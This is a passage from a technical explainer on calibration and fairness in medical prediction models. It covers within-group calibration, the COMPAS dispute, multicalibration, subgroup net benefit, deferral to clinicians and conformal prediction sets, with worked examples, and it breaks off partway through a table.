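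By the substitute labels, about 19% of White patients had Alzheimer's, nearly twice the outside estimate of 10%. UCLA's patients may differ from the general population, but a model calibrated to labels for memory loss and other dementias would probably overstate the risk of Alzheimer's itself.

*Clinically Informed Semi-Supervised Learning Improves Disease Annotation and Equity* (Moradi, Shah and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to identify types of glaucoma, a group of eye diseases, from doctors' notes. One part of the system generates artificial examples from unlabelled notes and patients' age, race and gender, and another learns to classify the real notes. With a quarter of the labels, the model was more accurate than the other models for every racial group, both genders and all three age bands.

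Moradi and colleagues also found that their model was the least uncertain of those they compared in every group, and took this as a sign of reliability. But in one analysis, its average confidence was 99.0% while its accuracy was 89.0%. A standard semi-supervised version was even more overconfident, with 97.5% confidence and 82.9% accuracy. They didn't compare confidence with accuracy for each group, and their test set of 105 patients would have been too small to do so precisely. If it had the same racial mix as the rest of the labelled data, only about 31 of the patients were Black.

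Khan et al. (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Semi-Supervised Fetal Head Segmentation with Boundary-Positive Contrast*, checked the pseudo-labels themselves. Their method outlines fetal heads in ultrasound images and calibrates the model's confidence before deciding which pseudo-labels to accept. This lowered the ECE and Brier score of the accepted pseudo-labels, with the largest reductions within two pixels of the head's edge. They reported results by image region, not by type of patient. Measuring the same scores for each patient group would show whether a filter accepts confident mistakes more often for some groups than for others.

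## What calibration within groups does and does not make fair

Calibration within groups means that a model's probabilities are right for each group separately. If a model gives some men and some women a 20% risk of a disease, about 20% of those men and about 20% of those women should turn out to have it. The main argument for it is that doctors can use one threshold for everyone. If treatment has the same benefit and harm for men and women, a doctor who treats everybody above a 15% risk makes the same decision for men and women with the same risk.

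Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider what happens without calibration within groups. Suppose a score of 20% corresponds to a real risk of 10% for men and 30% for women. A doctor who knows this has a good reason to treat a man and a woman differently even when they have the same score. Calibrating the score for both groups removes that reason.

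Calibration within groups applies only to the outcome that the labels record. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was nearly calibrated for cost among both Black and White patients, but it underestimated how ill the Black patients were. Even with perfect labels, a model can be calibrated within every group and still serve some people badly.

### When a calibrated score is too coarse

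Suppose that half of the women at a clinic smoke and have a 35% risk of a disease, while the other half don't smoke and have a 5% risk. A model predicts a 20% risk for every woman. This is perfectly calibrated for women, because 20% of them get the disease. The men have the same mix of risks, but the model correctly predicts 35% for those who smoke and 5% for those who don't. If the clinic treats patients whose predicted risk is above 25%, the results for 200 men and 200 women are as follows.

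| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People who will get the disease | 40 | 40 |
| People treated | 100 | 0 |
| Future cases among those treated | 35 | 0 |

The model is calibrated for both sexes, and the doctors use the same threshold for both, yet they miss every high-risk woman. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender that fails a poorer community in the same way. The lender expects little profit there, so it concentrates on predicting repayment elsewhere and gives everyone in the community the same low probability of repaying, which means that residents who would have repaid can't get a loan.

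Scarce data can produce the same result without anyone neglecting a group on purpose. Suppose the clinic has labels for only 20 women, four of whom are ill, and its records contain 50 yes-or-no features that each split the women evenly. Even if none of the features were related to the disease, about four of them would have all four ill women on one side by chance. Smoking would look no more convincing than these. A cautious training method ignores patterns that chance could easily explain, so it gives every woman the average risk of 20%. With 2,000 labelled women, there would be about 350 cases among the smokers and 50 among the non-smokers, and the method would detect the difference. A group with few labels is therefore more likely to have its average risk assigned to every member.

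More labels wouldn't help if the records didn't say who smokes, just as they wouldn't help with the thin credit files.

### Why error rates differ when prevalence does

Another common definition of fairness, equalised odds, requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. It usually conflicts with making a positive result equally likely to be correct in each group. Chouldechova (2017) shows why with a short formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*.

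Take a group of *N* people, a share *p* of whom are ill. If TPR is the true positive rate, the model correctly flags *Np* × TPR of them. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are ill, so for every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the *N*(1 − *p*) healthy people gives the false positive rate:

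$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times\text{TPR}$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate but different prevalences, their false positive rates have to differ. The table shows two groups of 1,000 people with a PPV of 0.6 and a true positive rate of 0.7.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 100 | 300 |
| True positives | 70 | 210 |
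| False positives | 47 | 140 |
| Healthy people | 900 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 20% |

Group B has three times as many true positives, so it also has three times as many false positives, and these are spread over fewer healthy people. A healthy person in group B is therefore almost four times as likely to get a false positive.

To equalise the false positive rates, we could lower group B's to 5.2% while keeping its PPV the same, but the model would then find only 18% of the group's ill people instead of 70%. Alternatively, we could let the PPVs differ. Flagging another 133 healthy people in group A would raise its false positive rate to 20%, but its PPV would fall to 28%, so a positive result would be much less likely to be correct there than in group B. Improving the model for group B would be far better. If it still found 70% of the group's ill people but had a false positive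 rate of 5.2%, the group's PPV would rise to 85%, which would leave the PPVs unequal but make nobody worse off.

### The theorem about average scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result about the scores themselves, without any threshold. They consider three conditions.

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
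- People who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have the same prevalence. We can see why by adding up the scores. Let *x* be the average score of the ill people and *y* the average score of the healthy people. In a calibrated group, the average score of all members equals the prevalence, so

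$$px + (1-p)y = p, \quad\text{which rearranges to}\quad y = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-x)$$

With a prevalence of 10%, *y* is (1 − *x*)/9. With a prevalence of 30%, it is 3(1 − *x*)/7. If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, both equations hold only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, so every ill person scores 100% and every healthy person scores 0%. If the prevalences are equal, the equations are identical and the three conditions no longer conflict. Giving everyone the prevalence as their score would then satisfy all three, although those scores would be useless for choosing whom to treat.

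Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If a score nearly meets all three conditions, then either its predictions are nearly perfect or the prevalences are nearly equal. The result holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to doctors and judges who estimate probabilities as much as to algorithms.

This theorem and Chouldechova's formula are easy to confuse, but the improved model for group B shows the difference. Suppose that in each group the model gives everyone it flags one score and everyone else another, and that each score equals the real risk. The scores would be 60% and 3% in group A, and 85% and 12% in group B. They are calibrated within both groups, and at a threshold of 50% the two groups have identical error rates. But the ill people in group A have an average score of 43%, compared with 63% in group B, so the theorem still holds. Calibration within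 groups therefore doesn't rule out equal error rates at one particular threshold unless the PPVs are also equal.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that unequal scores among people with the same outcome aren't necessarily unfair. In their example, a forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain and city B a 20% chance on each of ten days. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that its sunny days were just as sunny as B's but were given a much higher chance of rain. The forecaster had no way of knowing which days would be sunny, so the mayor is asking for something impossible.

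The weather comparison has limits, because mistreatment did not cause city A's weather. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that a lender might have good reason to depart from accurate probabilities when a group may have lower incomes because of past discrimination. They see less reason to do so for a genetic disorder such as Tay-Sachs disease, which is more common among Ashkenazi Jews. Lowering the predicted risk for Ashkenazi Jews to equalise false alarms between groups would not help anyone.

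### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over these criteria concerns COMPAS, a tool that gives American defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared its scores with whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, reoffended within two years. Among those who didn't reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had been labelled higher-risk (a score above 4), compared with 23% of White defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants had been labelled low-risk. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people.

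The company behind COMPAS, then called Northpointe, replied that a higher-risk label meant about the same for both groups. Its *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, equivant, objects that ProPublica's statistics didn't account for the groups' different rates of reoffending. Other researchers also found that, at each score, Black and White defendants reoffended at similar rates. This result is weaker than calibration within groups as defined here, because a score of 7 out of 10 isn't a probability.

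Chouldechova analysed ProPublica's data on 3,696 Black defendants, 51% of whom had reoffended, and 2,454 White defendants, 39% of whom had. With these rates, the formula shows that a label with equal predictive value for both groups must have unequal error rates. Among defendants labelled higher-risk, about 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the White ones reoffended, so the predictive values were similar. The gap in error rates was large at ProPublica's cut-off, which some critics thought was too low, and still large at a cut-off of 7. If the tool had kept the same predictive value but lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for White defendants, it would have missed about 70% of Black reoffenders.

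The gap can do harm even though it follows from arithmetic. If a higher-risk label added 12 months to a sentence, Black defendants who wouldn't reoffend would serve 2.6 months more on average than White defendants who wouldn't reoffend. Longer criminal records don't fully explain the gap. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, Black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of a higher-risk label that White defendants had, and still had 1.7 times the odds after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

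*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's data included some reoffenders who should have been left out because of when they were scored. Correcting this lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2%. It also changes the predictive values that the company relied on in its defence, but hardly affects the error rates that ProPublica relied on.

Label bias is a more serious problem for both sides. The data record whether the police caught someone again. American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes, according to figures Chouldechova cites. If they catch Black offenders more often than White ones, a score could be calibrated for arrests and still overestimate the risk that Black defendants will commit a crime.

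Which criterion matters more depends partly on what the score is for. A false positive is very harmful if it means a longer sentence, which is a strong reason to examine who bears the false positives. Chouldechova notes that other tools are meant to guide efforts to reduce reoffending, where a high score may lead to help. For those tools, as with a cheap blood test, false negatives may be the bigger concern.

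### Multicalibration

Multicalibration addresses the problem of coarse scores without trying to equalise error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it as calibration within every group in a large collection, which can include overlapping groups such as women, smokers and women over 60 who smoke. For each group *S* in the collection and each predicted risk *v*, the real risk has to be within a small tolerance α of the prediction:

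$$\bigl|\,P(\text{ill} \mid \text{in } S,\ \text{prediction } v) - v\,\bigr| \le \alpha$$

Under the full definition, this rule can fail for a small share of each group, at most α. The model that predicts a 20% risk for every woman fails the test if the collection of groups includes women who smoke, because their real risk is 35%.

1. Start with an existing model's predictions, or with 50% for everyone.
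2. Sort the members of each group into bins by predicted risk.
3. In each bin with enough people, compare the average prediction with the share of people who had the outcome.
4. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift every prediction in that bin by the difference.
5. Go through all the groups again, and stop when none of the bins needs a correction.

For the women at the clinic, the algorithm raises the smokers' predictions by 15 points and lowers the non-smokers' by 15. When groups overlap, it may need many rounds, because raising the predictions for smokers also changes the average for women over 60. But shifting a bin of *n* people by a gap of *d* reduces the total squared distance between the predictions and the real risks by *nd*², which is 2.25 for 100 smokers and a gap of 0.15. The total can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited.

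Checking the same labels repeatedly can lead an algorithm to correct its predictions to fit chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce this risk by limiting what the algorithm learns from the labels. The algorithm submits its current average prediction for a bin and is told either that it is close enough or a slightly noisy estimate of the right value.

They also prove an upper bound on how many labels are needed. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding groups raises it only slightly. But halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by about 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. Multicalibration therefore works best for organisations with a lot of data. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, describe a version that now runs in hundreds of models at Meta and doesn't require anyone to list the groups in advance.

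Correcting a model this way should reduce its accuracy only slightly, since the average squared error provably rises by less than six times the tolerance. For a rare disease, this limit isn't very reassuring. With a tolerance of 0.01, the limit is 0.06, while predicting the average risk for everyone gives an error of at most 0.0475 if the disease affects 5% of people. A correction that changes the predictions a lot must also make them more accurate, which is a more useful result.

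*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) found that ordinary training sometimes gave a low multicalibration error on its own, though adjusting the predictions afterwards usually reduced it further.

All of this assumes that the labels are right, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say explicitly that their method doesn't address unfair data.

### Tests on medical models

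Barda and colleagues ran the largest medical test in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (2021). They adapted the algorithm for two established models, using records from Clalit, a large Israeli health organisation. The Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE) predict the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, and FRAX predicts the risk of a broken bone. About a million patients were eligible for the test of each model. The groups were combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history.

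Both models were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for many of the groups. Barda and colleagues measured how far the average predicted risk in each group was from the share of people who had the event. The correction cut the variance of this measure across groups by 98.8% for the PCE and 94.3% for FRAX. Variance exaggerates improvements because it squares the differences, but the standard deviation also fell substantially, by about 89% and 76%.

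According to *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, Barda and colleagues used only groups of at least 5,000 people and held out 30% of the patients for testing. A hospital with a few hundred labels couldn't copy the method. The test patients came from the same population as the rest, so the study doesn't show whether the correction would work elsewhere. A correct average for each group also doesn't guarantee correct probabilities at each level of risk.

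Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, used smaller datasets to predict which emergency patients two Boston hospitals would admit. The data covered 160,016 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and 22,222 to Boston Children's Hospital. The researchers applied multicalibration either to race, ethnicity and gender separately or to their combinations, such as Asian women. The table shows the average ECE across the combined groups.

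| Correction | Beth Israel | Boston Children's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.083 | 0.111 |
| Each attribute separately | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| Combinations of attributes | 0.065 | 0.080 |

Correcting for combinations worked better, and the AUROC stayed within 0.01 of the original. But the remaining errors were far above the 0.01 tolerance Lett and colleagues set. The algorithm enforces that tolerance only on the data it learns from, and only for bins above a minimum size. At Boston Children's, the minimum was about 11 visits, too few to estimate a probability accurately.

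The admission labels may also be a problem. Beth Israel admitted 39% of White patients and 14% of Black patients. This difference could partly reflect how ill the patients were and partly reflect doctors' decisions. A model calibrated for admissions predicts whether doctors admitted a patient, which may differ from whether the patient needed a bed.

An average over groups can also hide a very bad result for one group. If a model's probabilities are off by 20 points for a group that makes up 1% of patients, this adds only 0.2 points to the overall expected calibration error (ECE). *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also reports the ECE of the worst group.

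### Skin cancer models with equal ranking

Many fairness benchmarks for medical images compare only how well models rank patients in each group. In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) added calibration to a benchmark of models that detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They focused on the winner of a 2020 competition and tested it on 10,982 images, 261 of which showed melanoma. The AUROC, which measures ranking, was 0.946 for women and 0.951 for men. It was 0.942 for people under 50 and 0.951 for older people. Within each age band, it did not differ significantly between men and women, so a benchmark based on AUROC would have shown little cause for concern.

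To test calibration, Dominique and colleagues trained models to predict where the melanoma model's probabilities would be wrong, using inputs such as patients' age and sex, the place on the body and the hospital. If such a model can predict errors in cases it hasn't seen, at least one group is miscalibrated. They found that the melanoma model overestimated some risks and underestimated others, with much stronger evidence of overestimation. Apart from the predicted risk, age was the most important factor.

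The result doesn't show how large the errors were for any age group. Dominique and colleagues set the tolerance to zero, so with enough images even a trivial error would count as miscalibration. The model's many false positives aren't good evidence of overestimation either, although they took them as a sign of it. They counted false positives at a threshold chosen to catch 95% of melanomas, so dividing every prediction by 20 would lower the threshold by the same factor and leave the count unchanged. A more likely clue is that the competition team added images from earlier years to get more melanomas, which can make predicted risks too high, as with the hyponatremia model.

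They also could not say much about skin colour. Their second dataset recorded skin tone for 603 images. Only 22 of these, including three melanomas, were from people with the fourth-lightest of six skin types, and none were from people with the two darkest. They therefore compared only the two lightest types.

### Levelling down and net benefit by group

Suppose a model finds 90% of ill men and 70% of ill women. A developer could equalise the rates by ignoring enough alerts for men to lower their rate to 70%. This would miss 20 more of every 100 ill men without helping any women. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, say that fairness methods often achieve equality in practice by levelling down like this, and that strict equality is the wrong aim for healthcare.

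They propose asking how much each group benefits from a model. Ordinary net benefit can't be compared between groups, because treating nobody gives zero for everyone, even though it does more harm to a group in which more people are ill. Their subgroup net benefit adds the group's starting point:

$$\text{sNB} = 1 - \pi + \lambda\left(\frac{\text{TP}}{N} - \frac{\text{FP}}{N}\times\frac{t}{1-t}\right)$$

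Here π is the share of the group who would get the disease without treatment, and the part in brackets is the ordinary net benefit at threshold *t*. The weight λ is how effective the treatment is, from 0 if it does nothing to 1 if it prevents every case.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts who will develop type 2 diabetes within five years, using data from 477,558 people in UK Biobank. They assumed that people with a risk above 15% would join a diet and exercise programme that prevents 58% of cases. The table gives the subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people, where 10,000 would mean that diabetes caused the group no harm.

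| Ethnic group | Nobody treated | With the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

Every group gained, and the gap between White and Asian people shrank from 421 to 373. Someone who looked only at the gap might also have approved of sending a random 5% of people to the programme, which narrowed the gap by harming both groups with unnecessary treatment.

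If there are enough places, doctors can use the best threshold in each group and nobody has to lose out, but a shortage means choosing who gets a place. In a second example, on lung cancer screening, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues supposed that only 3% of people could get a scan. Depending on how the scans were shared out, the net benefit for the most deprived fifth of people varied by 4.2 per 10,000, while that for the whole population varied by only 0.8. Favouring the most deprived people would therefore reduce the overall net benefit only slightly, though whether to do so is still a value judgement.

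The measure needs a threshold and an estimate of how well treatment works, and both may differ between groups. If doctors miss more diabetes in one group, that group will look healthier than it is. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't correct for such measurement errors, and that small groups give imprecise results. A gain also doesn't show that a group gained as much as it could have. A version of the model that underestimated Asian people's risk still gave them a gain of about 23.

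Helping the worst-off group also doesn't have to mean levelling down, or making results worse for other groups. Besides multicalibration, Lett and colleagues tested a method that lowers the highest false negative rate in any group while keeping overall accuracy high. At Beth Israel, the average false negative rate across groups fell from 14.2% to 12.5%, with almost no change in AUROC. This is evidence that improving fairness doesn't always reduce accuracy. The method doesn't require equal rates, so it fits the critics' advice to improve results for the worst-off group instead of making them the same for everyone.

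In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) think that equal performance for every group may often be impossible. They would still let doctors use a model that performs unequally if it came with something like the leaflet in a box of medicine, listing its performance for each group and warning about groups with little data. They add that the leaflet mustn't become an excuse for not improving the model.

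### Race as a predictor

Calibration within groups sometimes requires a model to use a patient's group as an input. Suppose the patients in two equally large groups all have the same recorded features apart from their group, but 2% of one group and 6% of the other develop a disease. A model without the group as an input has to give everyone the same prediction. A prediction of 4%, the overall rate, is too high for the first group and too low for the second.

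The diabetes model shows that this can matter in practice. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues compared versions with and without ethnicity as a predictor. Without it, the model underestimated risk for Asian and Black people, and Asian people's gain fell from 55 to about 23 per 10,000. This evidence is fairly direct because the two versions were otherwise the same kind of model, trained on the same people. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* reports that older heart risk scores were unevenly calibrated across ethnic groups in Britain, and that the newer British scores, QRISK3 and QR4, include ethnicity.

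The PCE have separate equations for Black and White patients, but *Risk-enhancing factors and social determinants of health in risk assessment* found that the predictions were worst for Black men. In pooled research cohorts, the equations overestimated risk by 22% for White women and 48% for Black men. In a much larger group of patients from a California health system, the overestimates were 68% and 125%. For a Black man there with a true ten-year risk of 4%, the average prediction would have been 9%, which could lead to years of unnecessary medication.

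This study is weaker evidence against using race than the diabetes study is for it. The PCE also overestimated risk for White women, which means much of the error has nothing to do with race, and the results don't show that equations without race would have done better. They do show that including race doesn't guarantee calibration within racial groups. An adjustment that was right for the people in the original data can be wrong for others in the same racial category.

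Recalibrating a model for a new population doesn't always carry over to other patients either. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* tested the PCE in Singapore, where the equations for White patients overestimated risk among Chinese and Malay people. Recalibration improved the predictions for every ethnic group in one set of patients. In a second set, the recalibrated equations did better than the originals but were still wrong for Chinese men and women and for Malay women.

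Opponents of race as a predictor also worry that it encourages doctors to see race as a biological cause of disease. Swaminathan and colleagues' objection to recalibrating by ethnic group applies here too, because race may only stand in for other causes, such as diet. If a hospital can measure those causes, it may not need race as a predictor. Until it can, leaving race out may mean that some high-risk patients don't get preventive care. Whether or not the model uses race, the hospital has to record race or ethnicity for enough patients to check the model's calibration in each group.

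## Deferring uncertain cases to clinicians

A hospital can let a model handle the scans it is confident about and pass the uncertain ones to a radiologist. This is called deferral.

The usual rule is to defer a case when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. Suppose preventing one wrong diagnosis is worth 20 reviews, and radiologists never make mistakes. A review is then worthwhile whenever the model has more than a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong, so the hospital should defer every scan on which the model is less than 95% confident. Because real radiologists do make mistakes, the best threshold is somewhat lower.

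Deferring uncertain cases only works if the model's confidence is accurate. Suppose a model reads scans from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. In each group, it is 97% confident about 800 scans and 70% confident about the other 200, which the hospital defers to a radiologist. Among the 800 it keeps, the model is right for about 97% of the men but only 80% of the women, so 24 men and 160 women get a wrong diagnosis. No radiologist reviews those 160 women's scans, because the model was confident about them. Raising the confidence threshold to 98% would catch the mistakes, but only because the hospital would defer all 2,000 scans. Training on pseudo-labels can cause this kind of overconfidence, and multicalibration is one way to correct it.

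### When deferral widens the gap

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested how deferral affects different groups, using five image and text datasets in which models tend to learn a misleading shortcut. In the chest X-ray dataset, the task was to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in patients who don't have one. The model matters most for these patients, because their doctors may not know about the fluid yet.

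The researchers grouped the cases by their true answer and by whether the shortcut was present. One group was patients with an effusion but no tube or other device. They then raised the confidence threshold and measured accuracy on the cases the model kept. Average accuracy rose in all five collections, but results for the worst-off group were mixed.

| Collection | Task | Accuracy for the worst-off group as deferral increased |
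|---|---|---|
| 202,599 photographs of faces | Hair colour | Fell |
| 156,848 chest X-rays | Pleural effusion | Rose, then fell |
| 11,788 photographs of birds | Waterbird or landbird | Rose, then fell |
| 448,000 online comments | Toxic or not | Rose at some thresholds and fell at others |
| 412,349 pairs of sentences | Whether one sentence follows from the other | Rose slowly |

Even in the last collection, the gap between groups widened. When the model deferred half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group but from 77% to 95% for the next-worst.

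To explain this, Jones and colleagues gave each prediction a margin, which is the model's confidence with a plus sign if the prediction is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. On their scale, a confidence of 50% counts as 0 and 88% counts as 1. Deferral removes the cases with margins closest to zero. They proved that if a group's margins follow a symmetric curve such as a bell curve, accuracy on the remaining cases rises with the threshold when the group's accuracy before any deferral is above 50%, and falls when it is below 50%.

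The table applies this to three invented groups whose margins follow bell curves of the same width. The hospital defers every case with confidence below 88%.

| Group | Accuracy without deferral | Share deferred | Accuracy on the remaining cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 48% | 96% |
| B | 60% | 67% | 68% |
| C | 40% | 67% | 32% |

Groups A and B both improve, but the gap between them grows from 24 to 27 points. In group C, the model's most confident predictions are the most likely to be wrong. Accuracy on a yes-or-no question can easily fall below 50% in a group defined by its diagnosis. For example, a model that relies on chest tubes to detect effusions could classify most patients with an effusion but no tube as healthy.

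Deferral can still help group C as a whole. Without it, the model makes about 600 mistakes per 1,000 patients. With it, the model handles 332 patients and makes 227 mistakes, while doctors see the other 668. If the doctors get 15% of their cases wrong, the total is about 327 mistakes. However, two-thirds of the model's remaining predictions are wrong, and doctors may trust them more because the hospital has already removed the doubtful ones.

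As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained models to perform more equally across groups before deferring any cases. Their training method reduces the loss for whichever group has the highest loss, instead of the average loss. With these models, deferral improved accuracy for the worst-off group in all five collections. However, the method requires knowing each training example's group, and the groups in this study depended on the true answer, so it also requires labels.

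### Sets of possible diagnoses

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a set of possible diagnoses, with a guarantee of how often the set will contain the true one. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure. A hospital that wants the set to contain the true diagnosis for 90% of patients could apply it as follows.

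1. The hospital sets aside some labelled scans that the model hasn't trained on, say 19. These are the calibration set.
2. It gives each scan a score, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. If a patient had pneumonia and the model gave pneumonia 70%, the score is 0.30.
3. It sorts the *n* scores from lowest to highest and finds the one in position (*n* + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. With 19 scans, this is the 18th score. Suppose it is 0.85.
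4. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives a new patient 60% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure, 10% for a blood clot and 5% for cancer, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure.

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 19 others, the score for the true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions in the combined list. The set includes the true diagnosis in 18 of them. The model doesn't have to be calibrated, or even good, for this to hold, but a bad model will produce large sets.

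A hospital could also use prediction sets to decide which cases to defer, acting on the model's answer when the set contains one diagnosis and calling a doctor when it contains more. But even if the sets include the correct diagnosis for 90% of all patients, they can be wrong more often for patients who get a single diagnosis. If half of the patients get a single diagnosis and all the errors fall among them, a fifth of those diagnoses are wrong.

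### Coverage in each group

Coverage is the share of patients whose prediction set contains the true diagnosis. If coverage is 92% for 900 men and 72% for 100 women, overall coverage is 90%, so a hospital with a 90% target meets it even though coverage for women is 18 percentage points too low.

The standard solution is to run the procedure separately for each group. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, did this when predicting how much health care people use, with survey data from 15,656 Americans. The outcome was a number, so the model gave a range instead of a set.

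| Calibration | Coverage, white people | Coverage, non-white people | Average width, white people | Average width, non-white people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 87.1% | 92.0% | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| Each group separately | 90.2% | 90.4% | 3.15 | 2.74 |

In this case, calibrating everyone together gave white people too little coverage. A more flexible way of building the ranges gave nearly equal coverage (89.4% and 90.5%) even when everyone was calibrated together, but that result isn't guaranteed.

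Separate calibration made the ranges wider for white people. Romano and colleagues defend this difference, which might seem unfair, because a wider range reveals that the model's predictions are less certain for a group. This could prompt someone to collect more data or measure something more useful, whereas equally wide ranges would hide the problem.

Equal coverage for men and women can still hide a difference between ill and healthy people. If a fifth of the women are ill, 90% coverage could mean that the prediction set contains the true outcome for every healthy woman but only half of the ill ones. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) therefore proposes equal coverage among people with the same true outcome. It finds that this is generally incompatible with equal coverage for whole groups.

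### The cost of a small calibration set

Calibrating each group separately requires labels from each group. Suppose the hospital wants 95% coverage and has 18 labelled scans from a minority group. The position in step 3 is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 scores. No cut-off can guarantee the target, so the hospital has to give every patient in the group the set of all possible diagnoses, which meets the target but doesn't narrow down the diagnosis. Avoiding this problem requires at least 9 calibration patients from the group for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

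The hospital in the earlier example labelled 200 patients at random, and only 20 of them were from the minority group. To get 95% coverage for that group, it would have to keep 19 of the 20 for calibration and train on one.

Even with 19 patients, the guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. There is a 14% chance that the one set it has gives the group real coverage below 90%. *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a recommendation to use at least several hundred examples.

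Zhou and colleagues propose adding unlabelled cases to the calibration set, scoring each with a pseudo-label and correcting the score using a similar labelled case. Without the correction, the scores are too low because the pseudo-label is always the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. The cut-off is then too strict, and the prediction sets miss the true answer too often.

Suppose the model is 80% sure that an unlabelled scan is healthy, which gives a score of 0.20. The model was 79% sure that the most similar labelled scan was healthy, which gives a score of 0.21. But that patient was ill, and the model had given the true diagnosis a probability of only 6%, so the real score was 0.94. The labelled scan's two scores differ by 0.73, and adding this difference to the unlabelled scan's score gives 0.93. If the labelled patient had been healthy, the unlabelled scan's score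 would have stayed at 0.20.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, adding 4,000 unlabelled images to 20 labelled ones cut the average distance between coverage and its target by 77%. On a harder collection with 1,000 classes, adding 20,000 unlabelled images to 50 labelled ones cut that distance from 3.3 to 2.1 points.

These results may not carry over to a hospital with few labels. For CIFAR-10, the researchers had trained the model on the full labelled training set, so labels were scarce only for calibration. The corrections for all 4,000 images came from just 20 labelled ones. If a hospital's 20 labelled cases include no confident mistakes about women, the corrections can't show that such mistakes are common. The method also assumes that labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population, which is often untrue when doctors decide whom to test.

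*Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Einbinder, Ringel and Romano, 2024) offers a more cautious method. Suppose a hospital uses machine-made labels to check its sets on 10,000 unlabelled scans, and the sets appear to miss the true diagnosis 3% of the time. On 200 scans that experts have also labelled, the miss rate is 4% by the machine-made labels but 9% by the expert ones. The machine-made labels understate the miss rate by about 5 points, so the corrected estimate is 8%. The method then adds a margin for chance and chooses sets that keep the miss rate below the target. Inaccurate machine-made labels widen the margin but don't break the guarantee. This method also assumes a single population, and calibrating for a subgroup still leaves fewer labels.

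*Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction* (2026) mentions a method that uses simulated cases as extra calibration data, but the method's guarantee depends on how closely those cases resemble real ones.

### Who benefits from prediction sets

A set with the right coverage doesn't necessarily help the person who has to choose from it. Cresswell and colleagues tested this with 600 people recruited online, none of them chosen for medical expertise. A third guessed people's occupations from photographs shown for one second, a third guessed occupations from short biographies, and a third identified emotions in recorded speech. In each group, everyone answered 50 questions, some without help and others with sets that had a target coverage of 90%.

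The table shows how the sets changed the odds of a correct answer. A value of 1.34 means the odds were 34% higher than for people working without help, and a value below 1 means they were lower.

| Task and group shown | Sets calibrated for everyone together | Sets calibrated for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, younger people | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photographs, middle-aged people | 1.20 | 1.19 |
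| Photographs, older people | 1.08 | 0.91 |
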